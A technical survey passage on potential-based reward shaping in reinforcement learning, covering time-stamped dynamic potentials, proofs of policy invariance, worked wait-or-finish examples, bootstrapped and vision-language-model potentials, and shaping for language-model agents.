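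which pulls the shaping reward for that move, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), towards 35. Moves up and right never lead back to the same cell, so the potentials can settle, at values that rise with the distance from the start. The agents converged after about 800,000 actions on average, compared with about 3,500,000 when the advice covered only one of the two directions. If the advice had counted every move around a loop as progress, each lap would have raised the potentials further, without limit.

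Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential does not have to stabilize first. They noted that most earlier systems had followed Laud's rule, but one had worked without any guarantee that the potential would stabilize. In that system, described in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2008), a planner lists the high-level steps of a task, such as which rooms to enter and which flags to collect. The potential of a state is the number of the step it belongs to. A state outside the plan takes the number of the last step the agent reached, so its potential can change between visits.

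Grześ and Kudenko worried that continuous changes might harm convergence, so they stored the highest potential each of these states had received and never let the potential fall below it. These potentials can only rise, in whole steps and at most to the length of the plan, so they eventually stop changing. But the method doesn't guarantee that they stop before the agent's policy does.

### Time-stamped potentials

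Let Φ(s, t) be the potential of state s at time t. If the agent arrives in s at time t and in the next state s' at time t', Devlin and Kudenko's shaping reward is

F(s, t, s', t') = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t).

This formula adds a time argument to the one for a fixed potential. Here t is the time at which the agent arrived in s. The potential of s may change before the agent leaves, but the shaping reward still subtracts the value recorded on arrival.

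The proof follows one sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, which the agent reaches at times t₀, t₁, t₂, … while collecting task rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … Without shaping, its return is U = Σ γʲrⱼ, where j runs from 0 to infinity. With shaping, the return is

U_Φ = Σ γʲ [rⱼ + γΦ(sⱼ₊₁, tⱼ₊₁) − Φ(sⱼ, tⱼ)].

This splits into three sums:

U_Φ = Σ γʲrⱼ + Σ γʲ⁺¹Φ(sⱼ₊₁, tⱼ₊₁) − Σ γʲΦ(sⱼ, tⱼ).

The first sum is U. The second contains γΦ(s₁, t₁), γ²Φ(s₂, t₂) and so on. The third contains the same terms and one more, Φ(s₀, t₀), which has no counterpart. Therefore

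U_Φ = U − Φ(s₀, t₀).

A Q-value is an average of such returns, weighted by the probability of each sequence after the agent takes action a in state s. Every sequence carries the same deduction, so the average does too:

shaped Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, t).

The start term is the potential recorded when the agent arrived in s. It is fixed before the agent chooses an action, so it is the same for every action and doesn't change their ranking. The proof assumes no relation between a state's potentials at different times, so they can drift, jump or vary at random. Devlin and Kudenko showed in the same way that the Nash equilibria stay the same when several agents learn together.

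The cancellation depends on three conditions. The potential value added when the agent enters a state must be the same value subtracted when it leaves. Discounting must shrink potentials in the distant future to zero. If an episode ends, the agent must not be able to influence the term left over. The theorem therefore does not cover arbitrary bonuses that change over time, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. One system that relies on the theorem, presented by Müller and Kudenko (2026) in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keeps improving a learned potential throughout training.

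### Subtracting the number that was added

A program can easily break the first condition by accident if it stores only the current potential of each state and looks up both Φ(s') and Φ(s) when it computes the shaping reward. If the potential of s has changed since the agent arrived there, the program subtracts a different number from the one it added.

The wait-or-finish problem shows the damage. Suppose Φ(S) starts at 0 and falls by 0.2 at each step, while the terminal potential stays at 0. If the agent finishes at once, the program subtracts the newest potential, −0.2, so the agent receives 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If it waits, the newest potential of S appears at both ends of the transition. The first wait earns 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.2 = 0.02, the second 0.04, the third 0.06 and so on. The discounted total for waiting forever is

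0.02 × (1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.9)² = 2.0.

Waiting forever is now better than finishing, although it earns nothing in the original task.

With time-stamping, finishing at once is worth 1, because the recorded potential subtracted is 0. Waiting for one step earns 0.9 × (−0.2) − 0 = −0.18. Finishing on the next step earns 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is 1.08 after discounting. The total for waiting once is therefore −0.18 + 1.08 = 0.9, which is correct. An agent that waits forever loses a little at first and gains a little later, for a discounted total of 0.

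| Plan | No shaping | Newest potential at both ends | Time-stamped potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Wait once, then finish | 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.9 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The faulty version adds Φ(sⱼ, tⱼ) − Φ(sⱼ, tⱼ₊₁) to the agent's reward on every step, which is how much the state's potential falls while the agent is in it. In this example, that is 0.2 for every step the episode lasts. If the potential rises instead, the added term is negative, which could lead the agent to end an episode that it ought to prolong.

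The error arises because the potential changes along the trajectory. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this case from recomputing both terms of every reward with a single version of the potential. Rewards recomputed this way telescope as they would with a fixed potential.

### Potentials that grow and episodes that end

Devlin and Kudenko's proof sums over an infinite future and omits the end term, γⁿΦ(sₙ, tₙ). Bahrpeyma's restatement of the theorem adds the missing conditions. In a task that never ends, a single bound must hold for the potential of every state at every time. In an episodic task, the terminal potential must meet the same condition as it would if the potential function were fixed.

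A bound is sufficient, but it is more than the proof needs. The potential in the last example falls by 0.2 per step without limit, yet the end term still vanishes, because 0.9ⁿ shrinks much faster than 0.2n grows. The trouble starts when the potential grows as fast as discounting shrinks it. Let the potential of S after n steps be 2/0.9ⁿ, with a terminal potential of 0. Each wait then earns

0.9 × 2/0.9ⁿ⁺¹ − 2/0.9ⁿ = 0,

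so waiting forever is worth 0, the same as without shaping. An agent that finishes after n waits receives 1 − 2/0.9ⁿ at that point, which is worth 0.9ⁿ − 2 at the start. Finishing at once is therefore worth −1 and waiting once is worth −1.1. These two plans have each lost the start term of 2, but the agent that waits forever gets it back through an end term that never shrinks. Waiting forever has gone from the worst plan to the best, even though the time stamps are correct.

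Grześ notes that the analysis of the end term in episodes that stop also applies to potentials that change during learning. Setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops therefore works here too, whatever potential the same state has had at other times.

Time-indexed potentials also limit what an observer can learn about an agent's rewards by watching it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps T and maximises its reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its choices random. Suppose the observer knows the dynamics, the agent's exact policy π and the reward g for the final state. For any function v(t, s) that equals g at the final step, π is optimal for the reward f(t, s, a) = λ log πₜ(a|s) − γE[v(t+1, s')] + v(t, s), where E is the average over next states. Replacing one such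 function v₁ with another v₂ adds γE[Φ(t+1, s')] − Φ(t, s) to the reward, where Φ = v₁ − v₂. This is the expected shaping reward for a time-indexed potential Φ, which is zero at the final step because both functions equal g there. The observer therefore can't tell from the agent's behaviour which potential of this kind its reward contains. If the observer also knows that the reward doesn't change over time, they can determine it up to a constant, provided that the agent can reach every state in exactly T − 1 steps and that its choice of actions sufficiently changes how long it spends in each state.

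### Random potentials in a maze

Devlin and Kudenko tested their theorem with potentials that never converge. Q-learning agents had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gave 100, with no discounting. An episode restarted if it reached 1,000 steps. The learning rate was 0.05. The agents initially chose 40 per cent of their actions at random, and this share fell steadily to zero over the first 500 of 1,000 episodes. One group received no shaping. In the second group, each state an agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In the third, the random potential lay between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which tends to reward moving away from the goal.

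Over 100 runs, agents in all three groups learned to complete the maze in 41 steps, but both groups with shaping took longer to learn. Devlin and Kudenko called this the first published example of an agent converging under a shaping function known not to converge. They attributed the slower learning to the chosen potentials, which were either uninformative or misleading, and expected a good changing potential to speed up learning.

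The size of the random rewards also helps explain the delay. Two independent draws between 0 and 50 differ by about 17 on average, whereas an ordinary step gives a reward of −1. The draws cancel over a whole trajectory, but Q-learning updates its table after every step, so it has to average out this noise. The misleading potential adds less noise near the goal, where its range is narrow. This may be one reason the uniform potential was, according to Devlin and Kudenko, the worst possible case for this maze.

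The experiment is a weaker test of changing potentials than it may appear, because the potentials keep changing around fixed averages. In the second group the average is 25 in every state, so the shaping reward averages zero. In the third group the average is half the distance to the goal, so the potential is a fixed one with noise added. Neither group tests Laud's concern, which was about shaping rewards whose general direction keeps changing. The experiment would also be unlikely to reveal a mistake in the time-stamping. If the program had drawn a fresh potential on leaving a state instead of subtracting the recorded one, the average shaping reward would have been the same.

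The experiment also leaves a random potential at the end of the episode, because Devlin and Kudenko's rule assigns a potential to every state the agent enters, including the goal. With the uniform potential and no discounting, this final potential adds 25 to the return on average, whichever route the agent takes and even if it runs out of time, so it can't change which plan has the highest expected return. The misleading potential is zero at the goal because the distance there is zero. An agent that runs out of time far from the goal receives a bonus, but it is tiny compared with the penalty for 1,000 steps and the reward of 100 it missed.

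This protection depends on the details of the maze. With discounting, a terminal potential that averages 25 would be worth more to an agent that arrives sooner, which in the maze would only add to the existing reason to hurry. But in the wait-or-finish problem, a random terminal potential that averages −2 has the same effect on expected returns as a fixed value of −2, and the best plan is again never to finish. A random end term is harmless only if its discounted average is the same for every plan.

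### Why no initial Q-table has the same effect

Wiewiora proved that a fixed potential affects a Q-learner in the same way as adding Φ(s) to its initial Q-values. For a changing potential, Devlin and Kudenko compared a learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose Q-table starts with the potentials at the initial time t₀.

The two learners stay in step until they move from some state s to a state s' whose potential has changed. The first learner's correction then contains γΦ(s', t'), while the second learner's contains γΦ(s', t₀). After this update, the first learner's entry for the action it has just taken has moved, relative to the second learner's, by

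αγ[Φ(s', t') − Φ(s', t₀)].

The entries for the other actions in s haven't changed. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a potential that has risen from 0 to 2, the difference is 0.9. If two actions have similar values, this difference is enough to reverse their order, and the learners will then behave differently.

No other choice of initial values solves the problem. Suppose the second learner starts with some amount c(s) added to every entry for state s. The amount must be the same for all actions in s, since otherwise the learners could differ from their first choice. To make equal corrections, they need

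γc(s') − c(s) = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

on every transition. The left side is the same each time the agent moves from s to s'. The right side generally changes when the potentials do, so no single c can match it. Resetting the table whenever a potential changes doesn't help either, because it erases what the agent has learned. A changing potential can therefore give the agent new information during training, which an initial table can't.

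Devlin and Kudenko expected the resulting differences in behaviour to be temporary for a single agent, as long as the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. One of these conditions, that the agent keeps trying every action, matters more when the potential changes. For example, suppose a Q-learner in the wait-or-finish problem, with a learning rate of 1 and Φ(S) = 5, has settled on values of −4 for finishing and −4.1 for waiting. Φ(S) then drops to 0 between two episodes and stays there, so the correct values are now 1 and 0.9.

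If the agent finishes first, it receives 1 and immediately corrects its value for finishing. But if it explores by waiting, its new estimate for waiting is 0 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6. This is higher than the old value for finishing, so a greedy agent waits again. The estimate rises to −3.24, then −2.92, and continues toward 0, so the agent keeps waiting until exploration makes it finish once. This happens because the agent is comparing a value learned under the old potential with one learned under the new potential. Every further change in the potential can create the same mismatch.

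Laud's warning about diverging potentials still applies to the learner's table of values. If Φ(s, t) grows slowly without limit, discounting removes the end term and the optimal policies don't change. But the correct shaped values, Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, t), fall without limit, so the table has no fixed values to converge to.

### What the potential depends on

The 2012 proof takes the values Φ(s, t) as given. Bahrpeyma argues that the meaning of policy invariance depends on where these values come from, and presents this as a synthesis that goes beyond the theorem. A policy in the original problem assigns actions to states, so comparing the optimal policies of the original and shaped problems requires both to have suitable states. When the potential changes, the same step from the same state can earn different rewards, so the state of the shaped problem must include whatever determines the potential.

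| What determines the potential | Example | State needed for the shaped problem |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule fixed in advance | The potential shrinks by 1 per cent at each step | The task state and the time |
| A statistic that the program tracks | The potential is high in rarely visited states | The task state and the statistic |
| The learner's internals | The potential is the agent's current value estimate | The task state and everything that determines the estimate |

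In the simplest case, the potential changes on a schedule, which makes it a fixed function of state and time. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell then applies directly once the state includes the time. At every time, the best actions in each state are the same as in the original problem.

A tracked statistic works in the same way if its next value depends only on the current state and statistic, the action and chance, even if the agent can influence it. Let the potential of S in the wait-or-finish problem be 1/n, where n counts the visits to S, including the current one. On the first visit, finishing is worth 1 − 1 = 0. Waiting earns 0.9 × 1/2 − 1 = −0.55, and finishing next time adds 0.9 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.45, for a total of −0.1. Finishing is still better by 0.1, as in the original problem. But the shaped value of finishing is 0 on the first visit, 0.5 on the second and about 0.67 on the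 third, so each action's shaped Q-value now depends on both S and n.

A potential that depends on the current step of a plan or the agent's belief about a hidden state may seem to change even though the rule that assigns its values stays the same and only the input changes. Bahrpeyma classes this as fixed shaping over a larger state.

A potential that depends on the learner requires a much larger state, which may have to include value estimates, stored experience and the current policy. These quantities change with every update and differ between learners. Bahrpeyma points out that invariance over this combined process of learner and environment would not prove that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original task. The standard convergence results also assume a stationary process, and the combined process may not be stationary.

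Devlin and Kudenko, by contrast, wrote that their results justify the earlier systems that learned their potentials during training. The telescoping sum partly supports this claim. On any trajectory, the recorded potential values cancel regardless of how they were produced, and the value recorded on arrival in a state is the same for every action available there. This rules out gaining reward by going in circles, provided the end term is controlled. It doesn't show that learning will converge when each update to the agent's estimates also changes the potential, and therefore the rewards used in the next update.

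## Potentials learned from the agent's own estimates or from a model

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, V*, because the expected immediate shaped reward is then zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the wait-or-finish problem, V*(S) is 1, so the shaped reward is 1 − 1 = 0 for finishing and 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 for waiting. The −0.1 is the full loss from the delay, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead to discover it.

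Many agents keep an estimate of V* that improves with experience. Several methods use such an estimate, or a separate model's score for how good a state is, as the potential. These potentials carry information about the task, unlike the random ones in Devlin and Kudenko's maze.

### A coarse value function as the potential

In *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, Grześ and Kudenko (2010) learned the potential alongside the policy. They presented one version for agents without a model of the task and another for R-max, which learns a model and plans optimistically.

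Their earlier paper, *Learning Potential for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning with Tile Coding*, describes a method similar to the model-free version. Tile coding covers the state space with several overlapping grids and stores a number for each tile. A state's value is the sum of the numbers for the tiles that contain it, so an update in one state also changes the values of its neighbours. The agent learns its Q-values on fine tiles and a separate state-value function V on coarser ones. The effect of a reward spreads faster across coarse tiles, so V can guide the agent while the Q-values are still poor.

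The algorithm records V when the agent enters a state and subtracts the recorded value when the agent leaves, as the time-stamping theorem would later require. But it gives no shaping reward on the last step of an episode, a rule that Grześ later rejected, so the potential of the state just before the end stays in the return. The leftover is small here because the algorithm learns V from rewards divided by ten. In the mountain car task, where an episode ends with a reward of 1 or −1, it should be about 0.1 at most.

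Over 30 runs in mountain car, agents with the learned potential collected more reward than agents without it. In a car-parking task, the potential made results more consistent but no better on average. When Grześ and Kudenko doubled the size of the parking area, the potential improved average results. The coarse values mainly guide the agent toward the goal, which matters more when the goal is far away.

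*Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2009) computes the potential for R-max from a second, optimistic model. In this model, no walls initially block the agent and every action has its most likely effect, so the values start at or above the true ones and are then corrected by experience. Whenever R-max has tried another action often enough to rely on its data, it recomputes the potential and uses it to recalculate all the Q-values. The Q-values therefore all reflect the same version of the potential. A Q-learner updates one Q-value at a time, so its Q-values can reflect different versions.

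### The agent's own value estimate as the potential

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, did without a second value function. Their potential is the agent's current value estimate multiplied by a constant η:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, b),

where the maximum runs over the actions b available in s. Adding the resulting shaping reward to the usual Q-learning target gives

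r − η max Q(s, b) + γ(1 + η) max Q(s', a').

To study convergence, they applied this update to every entry of the table at once, averaging over the possible next states. Suppose two tables differ by at most d in any entry. After one update, they differ by at most (|η| + γ|1 + η|) × d. If the factor in brackets is below 1, repeated updates bring all starting tables to the same final table. This holds when

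−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

In the final table, the value of each state is V*(s)/(1 + η), so the potential and the Q-values are

Φ(s) = η/(1 + η) × V*(s) and Q(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − η/(1 + η) × V*(s).

The theorem statement omits the factor η from the potential, but the proof includes it. The amount deducted is the same for every action in a state, so the optimal policies remain optimal. Adamczyk and colleagues also showed that no fixed potential produces the same sequence of updates.

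The permitted range is narrow for positive scales. At its upper end, the final potential is only (1 − γ)/2 times V*. The scales that worked best in the experiments were well outside the permitted range.

| Discount factor | Upper limit on η | Final potential at that limit | Best scale in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (gridworld) | 0.11 | 10% of V* | About 0.33 |
| 0.99 (Atari) | 0.005 | 0.5% of V* | About 2 |

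The proof also gives no reason to expect faster learning, so the evidence for it is only experimental. Without shaping, each update multiplies the difference between two tables by at most γ. With shaping, this bound becomes |η| + γ|1 + η|, which is larger than γ for every permitted η other than zero, so the guaranteed rate of convergence is slower.

In a 7 by 7 gridworld with rare rewards, the best scale reduced the number of full-table updates needed for convergence by roughly 20 per cent. The larger test ran DQN, a form of Q-learning that stores its values in a neural network, on 40 Atari games. Adamczyk and colleagues tried six positive scales from 0.5 to 10 in each game, with five runs of 10 million steps per setting. The median score, measured relative to human play, rose from 45 to 60 per cent. With the best scale for each game, the score improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games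 and more than doubled in five, but fell in six. Comparing the best of six scales with a single baseline favours shaping, especially with only five runs each. In Pendulum, a control task with continuous actions, shaping also helped over a range of large scales. Negative scales, which the theorem permits down to −1, made performance worse in all the tests with neural networks.

Even the smallest positive scale in the Atari test was about a hundred times the proven limit. The learning rate may explain why such scales can work. For an agent that estimates only state values, the shaped update is

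V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 + η) [r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s)].

Adamczyk and colleagues point out that this is ordinary learning with smaller rewards and a larger learning rate. The convergence proof assumes α = 1, meaning that each update completely replaces the old estimate. With α = 1, a large η makes the agent overshoot, but a small α can compensate.

The wait-or-finish problem shows both outcomes for η = 2. If m is the larger of the two current entries, the new target is 1 − 2m for finishing and 0.7m for waiting. If each update replaces both entries with their targets, the entries for finishing and waiting go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 0, then to −1 and 0.7. They never settle, and the greedy choice keeps switching between the two actions. If each update instead moves both entries a tenth of the way to their targets, they converge to about 0.33 for finishing and 0.23 for waiting, so finishing ranks higher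 by the correct gap of 0.1.

### Q-values that carry potentials from different dates

The proof for bootstrapped shaping updates the whole table together. An agent that learns from experience updates one entry at a time, so its table can mix old and new potentials, as it did when Φ(S) dropped from 5 to 0 in the earlier example. If the agent last updated action a when the potential of s was Φₐ(s), and its estimates were otherwise exact, the entry is

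Q*(s, a) − Φₐ(s).

The invariance theorem compares actions under a single potential, so it doesn't apply to a table like this. Suppose the agent in the wait-or-finish problem last updated its estimate for finishing when Φ(S) was 0 and its estimate for waiting when Φ(S) was −0.5, its current value.

| Action | Φ(S) at the last update | Entry in the table | Correct entry now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
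| Wait | −0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A greedy agent waits at first, even though finishing is better. With a learning rate of 1, each wait earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.05, and the entry for waiting falls to 1.31 after the first wait, 1.23 after the second, and 0.98 after the sixth. That is below the old entry for finishing, so the agent finishes, receives 1.5, and from then on ranks finishing above waiting.

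The agent can rank two actions wrongly whenever their recorded potentials differ by more than their true values do. Here the potentials differ by 0.5 and the true values by 0.1. Such errors disappear if the potential converges and the agent keeps trying every action, because the entries in each state eventually contain almost the same potential. In bootstrapped shaping, the potential does converge if η is within the permitted range and the learning rate shrinks suitably, because standard results for Q-learning extend the convergence proof to agents that update one entry at a time. If the potential only fluctuates around a fixed average, a small learning rate averages out most of the differences. If it keeps drifting, the errors can recur indefinitely.

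The direction of the drift also matters. If the potential rises, an old entry has too little subtracted from it and looks too good, so a greedy agent tends to try the neglected action and thereby correct the entry. If the potential falls, the old entry looks too bad, and the agent may correct it only through exploration. When η is positive and all the estimates start at zero, bootstrapped potentials tend to rise in tasks that reward reaching the goal and fall in tasks that penalize each step.

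A program could remove the mismatch by adjusting all the entries for s whenever Φ(s) changes, for example by subtracting 0.5 from each if the potential rose by 0.5. But if each shaping reward uses the current potential for both of its states, the adjusted table would always equal an unshaped learner's table minus the current potential, and later revisions would not affect the agent's choices. In a table, a revised potential can influence behaviour only by making some entries out of date, so a better potential can steer the agent only through the same mismatch that misleads it in the example.

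### Training on stored experience

Deep reinforcement learning agents often store their transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The potential may have changed many times since the agent made a particular transition. Bahrpeyma distinguishes a clock that counts steps in the environment from one that counts revisions of the potential. If the two advance together, a shaping reward can use version k for the state the agent leaves and version k + 1 for the state it enters, because the next step's shaping reward will subtract version k + 1. With replay, the clocks no longer advance together, so the next step's shaping reward may not subtract the version that was added.

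Suppose the agent filled its buffer when Φ(S) was 0, and Φ(S) is now 0.5. If the program uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves but the current one for the state it enters, a stored transition in which the agent waits in S gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 each time the agent trains on it.

| Plan | No shaping | Old departure, new arrival | New potential at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
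| Finish now | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wait once, then finish | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.4 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The mixed version makes waiting forever the best plan. Recomputing the potentials of both states in each transition with the current potential function lowers every return by 0.5, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

A third option is to store the time-stamped shaping reward and never change it. The potentials still cancel along the original trajectory, but the agent trains on separate transitions from many trajectories. If it tried one action mostly early in training and another mostly late, the two actions' Q-values will contain potentials from different periods. This same mixed-date problem can last as long as the old transitions stay in the buffer.

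Recomputing the potential at both states in a transition turns training into a series of problems, each with a fixed potential and the original optimal policies. The correct Q-values still change whenever the potential does, so the network must keep adjusting estimates it learned under earlier potentials. The Atari agents of Adamczyk and colleagues work this way, recalculating the shaping reward for each training update. In their tests, taking the potential from the up-to-date network worked much better than taking it from the slowly changing copy that DQN keeps to stabilise learning.

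### Why the level of the potential matters

Müller and Kudenko's proposed constant shift of non-terminal potentials also matters for neural networks. They traced its effect to the first updates. If all Q-values start at Q₀, the target for a transition is the shaped reward plus γQ₀. The agent therefore raises its estimate for the action only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀.

For example, let γ be 0.99 and the initial Q-values 0.5, with no task reward before the goal. The threshold is then 0.005. A step that raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.205 earns 0.99 × 0.205 − 0.2, or about 0.003. This is below the threshold, so the agent lowers its estimate for the step and becomes less likely to repeat it, even though the step is progress. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from all non-terminal potentials, the same step earns about 0.008 and its estimate rises. A step in the opposite direction then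 earns about −0.002, so the agent learns to avoid it.

With a neural network, shifting the potential is more convenient than changing the initial values, because the network's initial outputs are harder to set than the entries of a table. Müller and Kudenko applied the shift with deep reinforcement learning in mountain car and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The shift still has the drawback at the end of an episode, when the agent in this example receives an extra 0.5 whether it has succeeded or failed.

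No constant gives the shaping reward the right sign at every step when the potential varies continuously. With a positive potential, a step forward earns a negative shaping reward if the potential rises by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. With a negative potential, a small step back can earn a positive shaping reward.

### A potential from a vision-language model

A value estimate contains little information until the agent has found some reward. In their 2026 system, Müller and Kudenko instead took the potential from a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about images. The designer supplies only a short description of the goal. After a period of unguided exploration, the system repeatedly draws pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks the vision-language model which one is closer to the goal. A second, smaller network learns a score g for each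 image from the answers, so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

exp(gᵢ) / [exp(gᵢ) + exp(gⱼ)].

Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine how the scores differ but not their overall level, which the analysis of initial Q-values shows to be important. The system limits the problem by mapping each score to a value between 0 and 1 and multiplying it by 0.9, so the potential is at most 0.9. The potential is zero in terminal states, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1. The shaped reward for the final step to the goal is therefore always at least 0.1, however high the potential was just before it.

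As the agent reaches new parts of the task, the vision-language model labels new pairs and the scoring network learns from them. After each round, the system recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer, using the latest potential at both ends of every transition. Müller and Kudenko cite the theorem of Devlin and Kudenko to justify revising the potential. But the system doesn't use time stamps for the stored transitions, and the theorem for fixed potentials applies anew after each revision.

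Müller and Kudenko tested the system on simulated robot tasks in Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, such as opening a drawer, using small vision-language models that need less compute but make more mistakes. The agents needed less experience to learn, and the benefit depended on the accuracy of the labels. An earlier system, RL-VLM-F, uses the learned score as the reward itself, so labelling errors can change what the agent is trying to achieve. Müller and Kudenko argue that if the score is used as a potential, such errors can only reduce the gain in learning speed. The errors do leave the optimal policies unchanged, but a bad potential can also slow learning, so an agent with a limited training budget may still end up with a worse policy.

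### Potentials for language-model agents

Language models that act as agents, for example by using websites, often receive a reward only when they complete a task. Researchers have adapted potentials to this setting, though some of their methods do not preserve policy invariance.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, started from training methods that let a model attempt the same task several times and compare the results. If an attempt fails, these methods tend to give all its actions similarly poor credit, including the useful ones. PGPO (Potential-Guided Policy Optimization) collects all the moments in these attempts when the agent saw exactly the same text from the environment. The potential of that observation is the average return that followed. For each action, PGPO then computes

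δ = γΦ(next observation) − Φ(current observation),

with γ = 1 by default. On the last step, the actual final reward replaces the next potential.

Suppose success followed a quarter of the visits to a closed cabinet and half of the visits to the opened cabinet. Opening it then earns δ = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, even in an attempt that later failed. PGPO compares this δ with the δ values of other actions taken after the same observation, standardises the result, and adds it to the ordinary training signal. It gives the added term more weight in tasks where fewer attempts succeed.

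Zheng and colleagues say explicitly that this is a training signal, not a reward transformation that preserves the optimal policy. PGPO credits each action with its own δ instead of a sum of δ over all later steps, so it lacks the telescoping sum that would preserve the optimal policy. Its justification is closer to that of a critic. If the potentials were the exact expected returns, with no discounting, the average δ for an action would measure how much better it is than the policy's usual choice. But the potentials are estimated from a few attempts, and two moments with the same current text can have different histories and prospects. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, PGPO performed strongly against earlier methods of this kind and added little computation.

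Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, rewarded a web-browsing agent for reaching intermediate milestones. They write that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in complex environments because the true potentials are unknown, and that practical methods, including their own, therefore give up guarantees to make learning easier. However, the invariance theorem doesn't require a true potential, although an accurate one matters for learning speed.

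Using milestones strictly as auxiliary rewards doesn't guarantee that they won't bias the agent against the main goal, although Wang and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that it does. The bonus that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle in circles was also added to the task reward.

The method nevertheless raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, an open model, from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent on WebArena-Lite, a test of web navigation. That increase reflects the whole training procedure. WebRL, an earlier open system that also uses reinforcement learning, is a closer comparison and reached 38.4 per cent. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the milestone rewards or tests whether they changed the optimal policy.

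### The same optimal policy at different speeds

The experiments in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* show that the choice of potential can matter a lot even when the guarantee holds almost exactly. The agents learned with PPO, a policy gradient method. They had to cross a small grid through a single opening in a line of lava or a wall, and could see only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 area around them. The study compared the potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The researchers fixed the conditions and statistical tests in advance and ran each condition with ten random seeds.

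In the lava task, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents with the straight-line potential or no shaping. The area under their learning curves was larger by 0.27 to 0.39, although the weakest comparison only just reached statistical significance. Compared with no shaping, the straight-line potential brought no detectable improvement and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. A separate bonus rewarded the agent for increases in potential without penalizing decreases. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus.

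PPO learns from individual rewards and short reward sequences, so it can respond to shaping rewards that cancel over a whole episode. Both distance potentials are negative before the goal, so an agent that stands still earns (γ − 1)Φ(s), a small positive reward that is larger far from the goal. With the shortest-path potential, these rewards can add up to about 3.2 before discounting if an agent stays near the start until the time limit, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps.

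The reward for standing still might explain why some agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view got stuck in loops in the wall task and never learned to reach the goal. The researchers tested this by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turns that reward into a small penalty. Some agents still got stuck, so the reward cannot be the whole explanation.

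## Turning arbitrary advice into a potential: a claim of invariance and its correction

Advice often takes the form of points for particular actions, such as 1 point whenever the agent moves towards the goal or pushes a cart to the side on which a pole is leaning. Adding such points directly to the task reward made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in circles. A designer who wants a guarantee that the advice will leave the optimal policy unchanged must first turn it into a potential.

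In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method that accepts any reward function as advice and learns a potential from it during training. They claimed that the optimal policy stays the same as long as the potential starts at zero. In 2020, Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this claim is wrong.

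### Why "do this action" is hard to write as a potential

Suppose a designer wants to encourage one action in one state, with no discounting. The obvious potential is 1 for that state-action pair and 0 for all others. Look-ahead advice then penalizes the agent for taking the encouraged action, because the agent receives the next potential minus the current one, which is 0 − 1 = −1.

Giving every recommended action a potential of 1 doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that goes from one recommended action to another receives a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0. The designer could raise the potentials of what follows a recommended action, but that requires knowing where the action leads. With the biased greedy choice, such a potential acts only as a set of initial Q-values.

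### Learning the potential from the advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues started from the shaping reward they wanted and worked back to the potential. Let A(s, a) be the advice reward. The shaping reward matches it if

γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a),

which rearranges to

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a').

This has the form of the Bellman equation for the Q-values of a policy, with −A in place of the task reward. The agent can therefore learn Φ in the same way as any other Q-values. It keeps a second table and, after each step, makes the Sarsa update

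Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [−A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)],

where a' is the action it takes next and β is the potential's own learning rate. The shaping reward for the step is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s', a') − Φₜ(s, a),

where Φₜ is the table before the update and Φₜ₊₁ the table after it. The main Q-table learns from the task reward plus F, and the agent chooses its actions from the main table alone.

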